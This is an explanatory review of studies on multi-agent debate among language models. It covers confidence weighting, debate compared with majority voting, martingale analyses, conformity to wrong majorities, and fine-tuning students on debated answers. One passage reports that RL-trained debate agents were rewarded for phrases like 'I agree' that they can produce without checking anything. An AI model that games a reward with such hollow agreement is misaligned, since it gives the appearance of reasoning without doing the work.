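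Some of the gain from confidence scores only recovered accuracy that debate had lost. On MMLU, Llama alone scored 82.0%, which was better than the debate without scores. Phi-4 alone beat every debate on BIGGSM. Scores helped less when all three models debated together. The study didn't compare debate with a majority vote among repeated samples, so it can't show whether the extra computation would have been better used on independent answers.

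Better calibration often had surprisingly little effect on accuracy. Compared with raw stated scores, Platt scaling changed the result by half a point or less in five of the eight cases and added between 2.1 and 4.7 points in the other three.

Platt scaling made more difference to token probabilities. When GPT-4o-mini and Phi-4 disagreed on MMLU after the first round and one was right, the right one had the higher raw score in 61% of cases. After another round this fell to 27%, so choosing the more confident model would usually have given the wrong answer. With Platt scaling it was 57%. Platt scaling makes the two models' scores comparable, so that a model isn't favored just because its scores are usually high.

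### Training agents to use the scores

Zhu and colleagues trained agents to report better confidence scores and to respond to them. In the mathematical model they start from, every agent counts all answers equally, and debate doesn't raise the expected belief in the right answer. Weighting answers by their scores can change this if right answers tend to have higher scores. Suppose that 60% of answers are right, with an average score of 0.8, and the rest have an average of 0.5. The right answers then have about 71% of the total weight (0.48 out of 0.68), so agents that follow the weights move towards the right answer. The proof assumes that agents follow the weights, but Mistral mostly failed to do this in Yoffe and colleagues' test with perfect scores.

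The training used reinforcement learning with questions whose answers were known. Apart from a scaling factor, the reward for a score *w* between 0 and 1 was ln *w* if the answer was right and ln(1 − *w*) if it was wrong. An agent that is right with probability *p* then expects

*p* ln *w* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *w*)

The slope of this expression is *p*/*w* − (1 − *p*)/(1 − *w*), which is zero when *w* = *p*. The agent's expected reward is therefore highest when it reports its true chance of being right, and falls if it exaggerates.

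On a set of hard questions, this training reduced ECE from 0.257 to 0.167 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.217 to 0.153 for Qwen-2.5-7B. The models' stated confidence still differed from their accuracy by about 15 points or more on average. Agreement among repeated samples gave similar errors, 0.157 and 0.156, and was clearly better at giving right answers higher scores than wrong ones. A developer who can run the extra samples can therefore get scores at least as useful for filtering without training a model to report them.

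The second stage of training taught agents to revise their answers after reading others' answers and scores. At first, the agents stopped engaging with one another's reasoning and wrote only a final answer, because the reward depended on the answer and its score. The researchers then added a reward for phrases such as "I agree" and "but I think" and words such as "convinced" and "skeptical".

This encourages text that looks like discussion, but an agent can write "I agree" without checking anything, and a student model trained on the debate trace could learn to do the same.

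In the main tests, five copies of one model debated for five rounds. A control group had similar training without the reward for accurate confidence scores. Both groups started from first answers that the researchers had chosen for variety. Across six tests, the agents trained with confidence scores outperformed the control group by an average of about 2.0 points for Qwen and 0.9 for Llama. Qwen's largest gain was on CommonsenseQA, from 77.6% to 82.8%, while Llama's result on GSM8K was essentially unchanged.

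Without the specially chosen first answers, agents trained with scores beat a majority vote among five untrained copies by an average of about 1.3 points for Qwen and 2.5 for Llama. But these agents also had training on known answers and four more rounds of computation, so comparing them with the control group better shows what the scores contributed.

### Dropping doubtful answers

Confidence scores can be useful for building a training set even if they never change an answer, because a developer can use them to discard the examples most likely to be wrong. Elahi and colleagues tested ranking examples by confidence with 30 pairs of open models, from 3 to 32 billion parameters, on science questions, yes-or-no questions, hate-speech detection and two tests of whether a text supports or opposes something.

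Each pair of agents held one round of discussion after giving their first answers. In the researchers' method, an agent keeps its revised answer only if the discussion raised its confidence by more than a set amount. The system then combines the two agents' confidence scores using log-odds. If the agents disagree, it takes the more confident answer and lowers the combined confidence.

Ordinary debate did worse than the better single agent on four of the five tests, by 3 to 8 points of F1, a standard measure of accuracy. On the fifth, a set of science questions, it did better by 4.4 points. Keeping revisions only when confidence rose avoided nearly all of these losses, and results ranged from 0.9 points below the single agent to 3.4 points above it. This rule keeps an agent's correct first answer when the agent changed it without becoming more confident.

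To test the ranking, the researchers removed the least confident answers a few at a time and averaged the accuracy of those that remained. The median pair outscored its better single agent by 6.1 points when using token probabilities and by 4.7 points when using stated scores. For each test, the system learned its settings from between 195 and 2,354 questions with known answers.

The debate contributed little to this result. When the researchers combined the scores of the first answers without a debate, the median difference from the full method was 0.08 points with token probabilities, which is too small to distinguish from chance, and 0.45 points with stated scores. Most of the benefit for filtering came from having two models answer independently, which needs fewer model calls than a debate.

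### What the scores do for a student

ReConcile, DebUnc, ConfMAD and Confidence Composition all measure debate at answering time, and none of them fine-tunes a student on the results. Zhu and colleagues did train models, but they trained them to debate and tested them in debates. So none of the five compares a student trained on debates with confidence scores to one trained on debates without them.

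*MAD-OPD* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest experiment, which measured the effect of confidence on a trained student but used a different kind of training. A student with 4 billion parameters attempts a step of a task, such as choosing which software tool to use. Two larger teachers, with 14 and 8 billion parameters, debate the same situation for two rounds and rate their confidence from 0 to 100. They then give their own probabilities for each next token in the student's attempt. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teachers', with more weight on the more confident teacher. The student never reads the debate and works alone in the test.

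A teacher with confidence *c* gets a weight proportional to *e*^(*c*/100). If one teacher reports 90 and the other 60, they get 57% and 43% of the weight, whereas weighting by log-odds would give the first teacher about 84%. Even if they report 100 and 0, the confident teacher gets only 73%, which limits the harm an overconfident teacher can do.

Confidence weighting added 1.7 points to the student's average on three tool-use benchmarks, and the full method raised that average from 18.7% before training to 25.7%. This is some evidence that confidence scores can improve a student, but it comes from one combination of models. Wang and colleagues also selected the saved version of each student that did best on the benchmarks, which makes small differences less reliable. Both teachers were larger than the student, so this is distillation from more capable models. The scores may have helped mainly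 by favouring the 14-billion-parameter teacher, and a fixed extra weight for that teacher might have worked just as well.

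## Is a debated answer right more often than a simple majority vote?

A debated answer is usually not right more often than a majority vote when both methods can generate the same number of answers. Debate among small models clearly beats a single answer, but in most controlled tests a vote among independent samples does as well as debate or slightly better, and it uses less compute. Debate is most likely to help on questions where a vote fails because the agents share a mistake or all give different answers. These results concern the accuracy of the labels before any student model trains on them.

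### What a vote can do on its own

Suppose three agents answer a yes-or-no question. Each is right 60% of the time, and they make their mistakes independently. The majority is right if all three agents are right or if exactly two are:

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648

The vote is therefore right 64.8% of the time, although no agent does better than 60%. With nine agents the figure is 73.3%, and it approaches 100% as more agents are added. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published this result in 1785. Voting can also lower accuracy. If each agent is right only 40% of the time, a vote of three is right 35.2% of the time and a vote of nine 26.7%.

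Yes-or-no questions are the worst case for weak voters, because all the wrong votes go to the same answer. On a question like the muffin problem, wrong answers can differ. If three agents are each right 40% of the time and no two ever make the same mistake, a vote with random tie-breaks is right 49.6% of the time. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) prove more generally that, with enough voters, the right answer almost always wins if it is more common than any single wrong answer. If each voter picks the right answer 40% of the time and each of three wrong answers 20% of the time, their guarantee needs more than 100 voters, so it doesn't apply to a team of three or nine.

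A debate should be compared with a majority vote that uses the same number of model calls. The muffin debate took ten. By Condorcet's calculation, a vote among ten independent samples, with ties settled by a coin toss, would be right 73.3% of the time in the 60% example, the same as a vote among nine. A vote on only the debate's three first answers would be right 64.8% of the time. If the debate scored 70%, it would look about five points better than that smaller vote, but using the same ten calls for independent samples would have gained more than eight.

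### Mistakes that the agents share

The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent, which is unrealistic for copies of one model. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on half of the questions and 30% of the time on the other half, which contain some trap that usually misleads it. Its average is still 60%. But when one copy gets a question wrong, another copy also gets it wrong 62.5% of the time, instead of the 40% expected if mistakes were independent.

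A vote of three is now right on 59.4% of the questions, and a vote of nine on 54.9%. With nine votes, accuracy is almost perfect on the easy half but only about 10% on the hard half, compared with 30% for a single answer. A developer who pays for more samples would therefore get a worse training set.

The best argument for debate is that it might help with questions on which the model usually makes the same mistake. Taking more samples for a majority vote can't help with these questions, but in a debate, an agent that avoided the mistake might be able to explain it to the others.

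### Why similar agents follow the majority

Estornell and Liu explain why this is difficult. In their theory, an agent first infers a "concept" θ, roughly a way of understanding the question, and then answers accordingly. If *zⱼ* is the previous response of agent *j*, then

P(next answer) ∝ Σ_θ P(next answer | θ) · P(question | θ) · P(θ) · ∏ⱼ P(*zⱼ* | θ)

The terms before the final product represent what the agent would consider by itself. The final product represents the influence of the previous responses, with one factor for each response.

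On the muffin problem, suppose an agent favours the right reading over the one that ignores the burnt muffins by 3 to 1, and that an answer of $225 is twice as likely under the wrong reading as under the right one. After one such answer the odds are 3 to 2, and after two they are 3 to 4, so two mistaken answers from other agents are enough to make it switch to the wrong reading. The formula treats each answer as independent evidence. If the other agents are copies of one model and prone to the same mistake, the second $225 adds almost no evidence.

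Estornell and Liu prove that, with identical models, the chance that another round changes the most likely concept falls to zero as the team grows. They also prove that a debate's expected final accuracy falls as more agents share a misconception. The first result applies in the limit of very many agents, so it shows that agents are pulled toward the majority answer but not how strongly in a team of three. This pull can also help, because agents with a wrong answer will move toward a majority that is right.

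### The martingale argument

Choi and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without assuming a misconception. They model debate as a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value equals its current value, such as a gambler's money in a fair game.

In their model, each agent holds a weight for every possible answer and gives an answer with probability equal to that answer's share of the total weight. After each round, the agent adds 1 to an answer's weight for each agent that gave it, including itself. If three identical agents start with a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on a wrong one, each has a 60% chance of being right in the first round.

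| Right answers in round one | Probability | New weights (right, wrong) | New chance of being right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21.6% | 6, 2 | 75% |
| 2 | 43.2% | 5, 3 | 62.5% |
| 1 | 28.8% | 4, 4 | 50% |
| 0 | 6.4% | 3, 5 | 37.5% |

The average of the last column, weighted by the probabilities, is exactly 60%. This isn't a coincidence. If each of *N* agents is right with probability *p* and has a total weight of *S*, then its weight on the right answer is *pS*, and it expects to see *pN* right answers. Its expected new chance of being right is

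(*pS* + *pN*) / (*S* + *N*) = *p*

The same holds in every later round. Some debates go well and others go badly, and the two cancel out.

The theorem is about the average agent, so a vote after the debate can still beat a single answer. But the debate doesn't make the vote more accurate. In the example, a vote is right 64.8% of the time after the first round and 64.2% after the second. By the second round, all three agents have seen the same answers, so a bad first round misleads all of them.

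### What the theorem leaves out

The agents in this model only count answers and never read the reasoning behind them. The model therefore can't represent a case where agent B reads "150 − 12" and changes its answer to account for the burnt muffins it had left out. The theorem shows that a debate which merely spreads opinions gains nothing on average, but it doesn't prove that debate is useless.

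The theorem has other conditions too. The possible answers must form a fixed list, which *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) gives as one reason the result doesn't carry over to creative writing. Each agent's belief must also equal the average belief of the agents it sees, as it does when identical agents all read one another. The theorem doesn't need the agents' mistakes to be independent, although *Breaking the Martingale Curse* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that it does. The expected number of right answers is the sum of each agent's chance of being right, whether or not the agents tend to fail together, and only the gain from voting depends on independence.

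Choi and colleagues tested the prediction that debate would leave accuracy unchanged on average by tracking the mean accuracy of five agents after each exchange. With Qwen-2.5-7B, accuracy stayed near 80% on medical questions and rose from 82.3% to 83.4% on CommonsenseQA, but it fell from 49.4% to 40.5% on formal logic, which is worse than predicted. The reported figures also seem to start after the first exchange. On arithmetic, the first figure is 54.0%, while single Qwen agents scored 81.4%, so the first exchange may have lowered accuracy more than all the later ones.

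Debate raises the agents' expected belief in the right answer only if right answers have more influence than wrong ones. Using different models doesn't guarantee this. Choi and colleagues show that when different agents all read one another and have equal total weights, their collective belief in the right answer stays the same on average, so the strong agents' losses offset the weak agents' gains. Zhu and colleagues find that choosing varied first answers improves the starting point but leaves the later rounds a martingale, with no expected improvement from one round to the next. They also find that informative confidence scores can make those later rounds improve the agents' belief in the right answer.

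Another approach, used in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026), gives one agent more control. A leader answers while supporters only criticise. This removes the symmetry that the theorem requires, so improvement is possible, but the leader still has to recognise good criticism. Trained critics can also help if there are questions with known answers to train them on.

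To measure how much accuracy debate loses when agents abandon correct answers, Choi and colleagues used the answer key to lock in each agent's answer once it was right. After five exchanges, Qwen averaged 82.9% over seven tests, compared with 70.8% in ordinary debate. They then tried two rules that need no answer key. Under the first, an agent keeps its answer if it matches the last majority. Under the second, it adopts the majority's answer 30% of the time. Each rule gave an average of about 76% after two exchanges, while a majority vote on the first answers, without any debate, scored 76.9%.

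### Debate against voting

Researchers have doubted debate almost since the method was introduced. Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues examined several versions in *Should we be going MAD?* (2023). Choi and colleagues summarise the study as finding that debate did no better than advanced ways of prompting a single agent and was sensitive to its settings.

In Choi and colleagues' main comparison, which used five agents, Qwen-2.5-7B averaged 72.1% over seven tests with a single answer, 73.8% after two exchanges of debate and 76.9% with a majority vote on the first answers. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 62.0%, 69.3% and 72.4%. Debate needed 15 answers per question, while the vote needed 5. Qwen's gap between voting and debate comes entirely from arithmetic, where the vote scored 99% and debate 76%. On the other six tests, the vote averaged 73.2% and debate 73.4%. For Llama, the vote leads by about 2.5 points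 even without arithmetic.

The way answers are extracted can reverse such a result. A program has to find the final answer in each response, and it sometimes misreads a correct one. With the extraction method from Du and colleagues' original work, Choi and colleagues found that debate beat voting on GSM8K by 75.3% to 67.0%. When they made every agent put its answer in a fixed format, voting beat debate by 94.0% to 88.7%. Some of the early evidence for debate may therefore reflect answers that were easier for the program to read.

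*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) reports the largest comparison of debate and voting with equal numbers of answers. The study tested 23 open models, from 0.6 to 109 billion parameters, on 100 questions per task. Three copies of a model debated for three rounds, producing nine answers, and the control was a majority vote among nine independent samples from the same model. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

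| Test | One answer | Debate | Vote of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2 | 91.5 | 90.6 |
| GSM8K | 87.9 | 91.2 | 91.0 |
| MMLU | 69.9 | 76.5 | 76.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.6 | 78.3 | 80.6 |

Debate looks worthwhile compared with a single answer on everything except arithmetic, where there was little left to gain. It has no such advantage over a majority vote among nine samples. The only difference between debate and voting too large to put down to chance is voting's 2.3-point lead on CommonsenseQA.

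Debate also used more computation than independent sampling to produce the same number of answers. Debating agents wrote about as much text as the independent samples, but they had to reread one another's responses in every round. Debate processed 3.4 times as many tokens and took 1.6 times as long. The muffin debate would compare even less well, because only six of its ten calls produced answers and the other four went to the summariser.

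Ferreira and colleagues found a technical error that made debate look 1.8 points worse than voting. Five of their models wrote such long reasoning that the transcripts filled the space available for text, so the agents returned empty answers in the last round. When the researchers repeated those runs with more space, the difference shrank to 0.1 points.

Debate did no better than voting in teams of different models. Eighty teams of three models averaged 88.4% when they debated, while a vote among nine samples from the same three models averaged 89.4%. Mixing models still helped on knowledge questions, where some teams of weak and middling models beat their best member by at least ten points. In those cases debate gained 13.5 points on average, and voting gained 16.4. A developer with several small models should probably have them all vote rather than debate.

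In a separate test with ten mixed teams, accuracy rose from 84.6% in the first round to 87.2% in the second and then stayed level through the fifth. A developer who wants a debate has little reason to run more than two rounds.

### How right answers get lost

Agents that change their answers during debate may correct a mistake or abandon a right answer. More accurate agents have more right answers to lose and fewer wrong ones to fix. If 80 out of 100 first answers are right and debate makes 5% of those 80 wrong, 4 right answers are lost. To break even, the agents must correct 4 of the 20 wrong answers, or 20%. They therefore have to be much more willing to give up a wrong answer than a right one, which requires some ability to tell them apart.

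*Talk Isn't Always Cheap* reports that debate often made a team's majority vote less accurate. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield formed ten teams of three from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B and compared each team's vote before and after two exchanges. Debate lowered accuracy in 21 of the 30 combinations of team and test, including all ten on CommonsenseQA. On MMLU, three copies of Mistral fell from 33.6% to 24.4%, about the same as random guessing on four-option questions, and a team of one Llama and two Mistrals fell from 40.0% to 28.0%. On GSM8K, debate raised accuracy for six of the ten teams. The comparison favored debate, which used three times as many answers as the initial vote.

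Across the experiment, agents switched from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. They were most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent agreed with it. The researchers tried telling the agents that they would receive a payoff for correct answers and should maximise it, but this didn't significantly reduce switches from right to wrong, and in many cases there were more of them. The agents may have been unable to identify which answer would earn the payoff.

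Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, also found strong conformity in teams of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, with agents adopting the majority's answer up to 85.5% of the time. The final vote also discarded right answers that some agent had already produced, lowering accuracy by up to 32.3 percentage points. Debate was no more accurate than letting each agent revise its own work without seeing anyone else's, and it used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens.

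Debating agents sometimes switch to right answers more often than to wrong ones. In Ferreira and colleagues' debates, 7.6% of the agents' answers changed from wrong to right and 4.0% from right to wrong. Teams of different models overturned 63.7% of wrong first-round majorities, and teams of identical models overturned 42.9%. Although the agents did correct one another, voting among nine samples corrected at least as many mistakes, because the extra samples often outvoted a majority that had been wrong by chance.

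### Questions that a vote gets wrong

Taking more samples doesn't correct a majority vote when most of them share the same mistake, so debate should help most on such questions. Liu and colleagues tested this on questions from six benchmarks that a single agent consistently got wrong. With five agents, a majority vote was right on 14.0% of them and ordinary debate on 22.1%. Debate gained the most on science questions and logic puzzles, and almost nothing on one test of logical reading.

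This does show that debate can correct some answers that voting can't. But testing only questions that a lone agent gets wrong leaves out most of the cases where debate could turn a right answer into a wrong one, and those losses count on a full set of questions. A developer without an answer key also can't pick out the hard questions this way. The debates again used more model calls than the vote.

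Liu and colleagues' own system, AceMAD, is designed to find the one agent that has avoided the trap. Each agent states its belief and predicts the average belief of the others. An agent's score is 1 minus the squared distance between its prediction and the others' actual average belief. After each round, the system multiplies the agent's weight by *e*^(*η* × score), where *η* sets how fast the weights change.

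In an example with five agents, four confidently give the same wrong answer and the fifth gives the right one. Each of the four predicts that all the others will agree with it, but one doesn't, so its prediction scores 0.875. The fifth predicts that no other agent will agree with it and scores 1. If no agent changes position, then with *η* = 1 and the squared weights that AceMAD uses in its final vote, the fifth agent outweighs the other four combined after six rounds.

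A lone agent with a wrong answer gets the same bonus as one with a right answer if it correctly predicts that the others will disagree, so the method could promote the wrong agent when the majority is right. The proof assumes that the agent that can predict the others' answers also has the right answer, and the researchers selected test questions on which the majority tends to be wrong.

On those questions, AceMAD with GPT-4o-mini did much better than the best ordinary debate. The paper reports an average of 49.9%, a gain of 20.3 points, but the six test scores it lists average 43.3%, a gain of 13.6 points.

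Logic puzzles are another promising case, because a wrong solution often contains a contradiction that another agent can point out. Wu, Li and Li (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, used puzzles in which some characters always tell the truth, some always lie and some may do either. Three different models each proposed a full solution, then discussed the characters one at a time. The team's accuracy rose from 17.3% to 69.3% on puzzles with four characters, and from 3.3% to 36.0% on puzzles with eight.

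These are by far the largest gains in any of the studies, but they don't show that debate beats voting when both use the same number of responses. By a rough count, a debate about four characters takes 30 responses, while the starting figure comes from a vote among three. That vote was also a weak baseline, since the average agent alone solved 35.3% of these puzzles, twice as many as the vote did. When the agents couldn't agree about a character, a stronger model such as GPT-5 broke the tie.

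Even on these puzzles, agents often failed to resist a wrong majority. Gemini-2.5-flash, one of the stronger models, recovered in 34.4% of such cases, and the weaker Gemini-2.5-flash-lite recovered in only 3.6% in one team. When the majority was right, every model ended up right more than 97% of the time. The 3.6% figure is more relevant here because training sets of this kind rely on weaker models.

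Some modified debates beat voting in a fair comparison. *Remember and Reweight* (2026) adds a memory of past experience and confidence estimates to a debate with three agents and three rounds. This debate had higher average accuracy than a nine-sample vote with all three models tested. The vote improved as the number of samples rose from three to six to nine, so a comparison with three samples would have exaggerated debate's lead. But on economics questions where most of the Qwen3-8B agents began with a wrong answer, all three debate methods stayed below 10% accuracy.

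A developer could also vote first and debate only some of the questions. Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi (2026), in *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases*, tested this with Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-3-8B. They allowed each method up to 960 generated tokens per question, and debate tended to use more of them, so the comparison slightly favours debate. On 300 questions that require several facts, Llama scored 40.3% with a vote of three and 43.7% with debate, while Ministral scored 49.0% with the vote and 47.0% with debate. On GSM8K, debate lowered Llama's score from 83.3% to 60.7%.

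Behind Llama's small gain on the 300 questions are many changes in both directions. Debate fixed 47 answers that the vote got wrong and spoiled 37 that it got right. The outcome depended on how the three samples had split:

| Llama's three samples | Questions | Fixed by debate | Spoiled by debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agree | 127 | 17 | 18 |
| Two agree | 99 | 14 | 17 |
| All differ | 74 | 16 | 2 |

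When all three answers differ, a vote has no majority to follow, and debate can rarely replace a right answer with a wrong one because the starting answer is rarely right. On these questions, debate raised Llama's accuracy from 16% to 35%. The effect was weaker for Ministral, where debate corrected 14 answers and made 9 right answers wrong. Debating only these questions and voting on the rest gave overall scores of 45.0% for Llama and 50.7% for Ministral. Both scores are slightly higher than those from always voting or always debating, but the gains are small enough to be due to chance.

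For Llama, this rule keeps 17 unanimous wrong answers that debate would have corrected. These can't be separated by votes alone from the 18 unanimous correct answers that debate would have changed to wrong ones.

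## Does a model improve by imitating debated answers?

A model that imitates debated answers usually gets slightly better at answering alone. Most of the gains are a few points, and some are too small to distinguish from chance. The papers that report these gains also report larger ones, but those mostly come from letting the trained models debate again during the test. Imitation has helped most when the model being trained started out weak at the task or when a stronger model wrote the answers.

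In the main experiment, *Multiagent Finetuning*, Subramaniam and colleagues trained several copies of one model on debates among those copies, without an answer key.

### Sorting one debate into two kinds of training data

Three copies of a model debate 500 training problems for two rounds, and the majority answer in the last round becomes the label. Each copy then produces data for two new models, a generator that will write first answers and a critic that will revise answers after reading those of the other agents.

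A generator trains only on its agent's first-round responses that match the consensus answer. A critic trains on the agent's responses from the whole debate, provided that the last one matches the consensus. These examples fall into two groups. In *D*₋ the agent's first answer differed from the consensus, so the example contains a correction. In *D*₊ the agent agreed with the consensus from the start. The critic's training set mixes the two:

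*D* = *w* · *D*₋ + (1 − *w*) · *D*₊

The weight *w* is the share of examples that contain a correction. A critic trained with *w* near 1 might learn to change every answer it is given, because almost all of its examples would contain changed answers, while one trained with *w* near 0 would have few examples of a mistake being corrected.

In the muffin debate, agent A answered $207 in both rounds, so its pair of responses goes into *D*₊ for critic A. Agent B changed its answer from $225 to $207, so its pair goes into *D*₋ for critic B. Agent C ended at $225 and contributes nothing.

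The procedure can only compare answers with the consensus, so it can treat a new error as a correction. If the group had wrongly settled on $225, and an agent had switched to that from the correct answer of $207, its responses would have gone into *D*₋ as a good example of revising. A critic trained on many such cases would learn to give way to the majority.

Each generator and critic trains only on responses from its own agent. At test time, the three generators answer a new question, the three critics revise the answers, and a vote decides the final answer.

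### What the team scores and what one student scores

Subramaniam and colleagues compared this team with several alternatives on 500 test problems. Majority-vote fine-tuning trains the model on responses that match a vote among independent samples, and a vote also chooses its test answers. STaR uses an answer key for training, and the trained model answers each test question once. The table gives percentage accuracy on MATH for three of the study's four models.

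| Method | GPT-3.5 | Phi-3 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, answering alone | 46.8 | 45.6 | 16.6 |
| Untrained models, debating | 55.7 | 53.4 | 18.2 |
| STaR | 53.0 | 51.8 | 17.8 |
| Majority-vote fine-tuning | 53.4 | 48.6 | 18.9 |
| Fine-tuned generators and critics, debating | 60.6 | 58.8 | 22.5 |
| One model fine-tuned on debates, answering alone | 48.9 | 50.2 | 17.2 |

The team of generators and critics has the best score in every column, but most of its gain over the untrained model disappears when a single student trained on debate data answers without a debate at test time. The gain falls from 13.8 points to 2.1 for GPT-3.5, from 13.2 to 4.6 for Phi-3, and from 5.9 to 0.6 for Mistral. Untrained copies of GPT-3.5 gained 8.9 points just by debating.

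The gains are small and uncertain. Each score has a standard error of about 2 points, so the difference between two scores has a standard error of about 3 points. LLaMA-3, the fourth model, rose from 46.8% to 48.8%, which is less than that standard error. All four students improved, by 2.3 points on average. If the errors are independent, the standard error of that average is about 1.5 points, so a real improvement is likely but far from certain.

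The single student also scored below STaR's student with all three models in the table. STaR uses the correct answers in training, so this result suggests that a developer with an answer key should use it, but doesn't show that debate is a poor source of labels.

The results on the easier GSM8K problems were more mixed. GPT-3.5 gained nothing when answering alone, but Mistral rose from 35.6% to 51.2%, a change much too large to be due to chance. Majority-vote fine-tuning and STaR both brought Mistral to about 45%, even though the majority-vote score includes a vote at test time. Mistral's rise to 51.2% is the study's best result for debate as a source of training data.

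Another way to read these numbers is to ask how much of debate's advantage a single student absorbs:

share absorbed = (trained student − untrained model) / (untrained debate − untrained model)

Before fine-tuning, copies of Mistral reached 52.6% on GSM8K by debating, 17.0 points more than a single copy. A single model fine-tuned on the debated answers gained 15.6 points, or about 92% of that improvement. On the harder MATH problems, the share was 59% for Phi-3 and only 24% for GPT-3.5, so much of the improvement still required a debate. If imitation always worked as well as it did for Mistral on GSM8K, a developer could run debates only during training and then use a single model.

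The reported results don't include a score for a student fine-tuned on majority-vote labels and answering alone, so the table can't show whether debated labels make a better single student than voted ones.

### How can wrong labels teach anything?

Debate among copies of GPT-3.5 that have not been fine-tuned gets about 44% of MATH test problems wrong, and debate among copies of Mistral gets about four in five wrong. If accuracy on the training problems is similar, the labels are wrong about as often. Training on this data still helps, though that may seem odd.

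Part of the explanation is that the share of right responses in the training set can be higher than the share of right labels. Wrong answers to a maths problem tend to differ from one another, so fewer responses match a wrong consensus than a right one. Suppose the consensus is right on 275 of 500 problems. When it is right, an average of 2.6 of the three agents gave that answer in the first round, and when it is wrong, only 1.4 did. The generators then train on 715 right responses and 315 wrong ones, so 69% of the training examples are right although only 55% of the labels are. A student that starts at 47% accuracy is therefore imitating responses that are right much more often than its own.

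A wrong response can also contain useful reasoning. In a word problem about selling muffins, an agent that answers $225 for 25 boxes fails to subtract the burnt muffins, but it correctly divides by the number in a box and multiplies by the price. Random errors differ between examples and partly cancel out in training. Errors that the agents share are more harmful because they recur in the same form and the filter keeps them.

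Some of the benefit may come from seeing well-organized solutions rather than from the labels. A model may know how to solve a problem but skip steps, stop too early or present its answer badly, and any set of orderly solutions could correct those habits. In *AgentArk*, Luo, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma-7B, an older Google model, on debates by Qwen3-8B, and their results fit this explanation. Training on debates about GSM8K problems raised its GSM8K score from 51.1% to 64.5%. Training instead on debates about medical exam questions, which teach little about grade-school arithmetic, still raised it to 60.4%.

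So a large part of Gemma's improvement probably came from learning how to set out a solution. The same may be true of Mistral on GSM8K, where a low starting score left room for this kind of gain. It would also explain why GPT-3.5, which started at about 75%, gained nothing. Setting out solutions better can only help with problems that the model already has the knowledge to solve.

### What happens when a model does this again?

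If one cycle of debate and training helps, a developer might run another with the improved model. When Subramaniam and colleagues tried this on MATH, a single student did best after one cycle and then got worse, but the separately trained generators and critics kept improving over five cycles, and the Phi-3 team's score rose from 58.8% to 66.0%. Srivastava and colleagues' *Debate, Train, Evolve* also repeats the cycle.

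The filter itself makes a model less varied. Take a question with two possible answers, A and B, and suppose the model gives A with probability *p*. Three copies answer, and the filter keeps the responses that match the majority. If all three say A, which happens with probability *p*³, it keeps three A responses. If two say A, which happens with probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*), it keeps two. The same reasoning applies to B, and the share of A among the kept responses is

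*p*′ = [*p*³ + 2*p*²(1 − *p*)] / [*p*³ + (1 − *p*)³ + 2*p*(1 − *p*)]

If *p* is 0.60, *p*′ is about 0.66, so a student that reproduces this share exactly gives A 66% of the time. Repeating the calculation gives 76%, 87%, 97% and, after five cycles in total, more than 99%.

This helps if A is right, but if B is right, the model goes from answering correctly 40% of the time to almost never. On a test with equal numbers of questions where A is right and where B is right, average accuracy stays at 50% throughout. By the fifth cycle, all three copies nearly always give the same answer, so there is almost no disagreement left for a vote or a debate to resolve.

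This simple model leaves out the exchange between agents, and it predicts that the student's performance will level off, whereas the real student got worse. The decline probably has other causes too, such as overfitting to a small set of problems, where the student learns the details of its own earlier responses, including the mistakes.

Training each agent on separate data slows the loss of variety in their solutions. If agent A tends to set up equations and agent B tends to work through the quantities one at a time, each trains mainly on its own method. A single student trained on both methods might settle on the more common one.

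Subramaniam and colleagues measured this variety in several ways. One measure is the average of −log *p* over the tokens of one agent's response, where *p* is the probability that another agent assigns to each token. A higher value means that the second agent would be less likely to write such a response. Another measure is the distance between the responses' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent their meaning. The specialised agents' responses remained varied over repeated training, while a single model's responses became more alike.

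An agent that wrote nonsense would look very different from the other agents on these measures, so variety alone doesn't show usefulness. The rise in accuracy suggests that the differences helped, but the 66.0% is the score of a team in debate. It doesn't show that five cycles would produce a better model for use on its own.

### The price of specialised agents

The finished Phi-3 team consists of six fine-tuned models, three generators and three critics. A developer has to store all six and run them on every question, along with the summariser. The specialised models therefore still have to debate at the time of use, which imitation was supposed to make unnecessary. For the open models, Subramaniam and colleagues used four high-end Nvidia GPUs. The models took up between 120 and 240 gigabytes of GPU memory, and running them on the test problems took 12 to 24 hours.

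A later experiment raises doubts about how much the six separate models contribute. In *MADA-RL*, Pulici, Chu and colleagues (2026) applied the same division into generators and critics to a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, but used reinforcement learning with known answers instead of imitation. Each of the three agent pairs trained on its own 7,500 maths problems, and a critic received a larger reward when it was right on questions that the generators had got wrong.

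Averaged over five maths tests, a trained generator scored 36.7% alone, and the untrained model scored 36.1%. The trained generator's average rose to 41.9% after the critics revised its answers. Debate at test time therefore accounted for 5.2 points of the 5.8-point gain over the untrained model alone, just as it had accounted for most of the gain for GPT-3.5. The untrained model gained 3.8 points from the same debate process.

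Pulici and colleagues then replaced the three different generators with copies of one of them, and did the same with the critics. Accuracy fell by 0.6 points to 41.3%, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 1.5 points to a gain of 0.3. This result is consistent with a modest benefit from separate training, but not a large one. But the experiment covered only one cycle, and the advantage of specialised agents in *Multiagent Finetuning* grew over several cycles.

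Pulici and colleagues trained small adapters that add only 18.5 million parameters per agent, so six versions of a model take much less compute to train and much less storage. The adapters don't shorten the debate, though. The agents still generated about 33,800 tokens per question, and the researchers didn't test whether a vote using the same number of tokens would have done as well.

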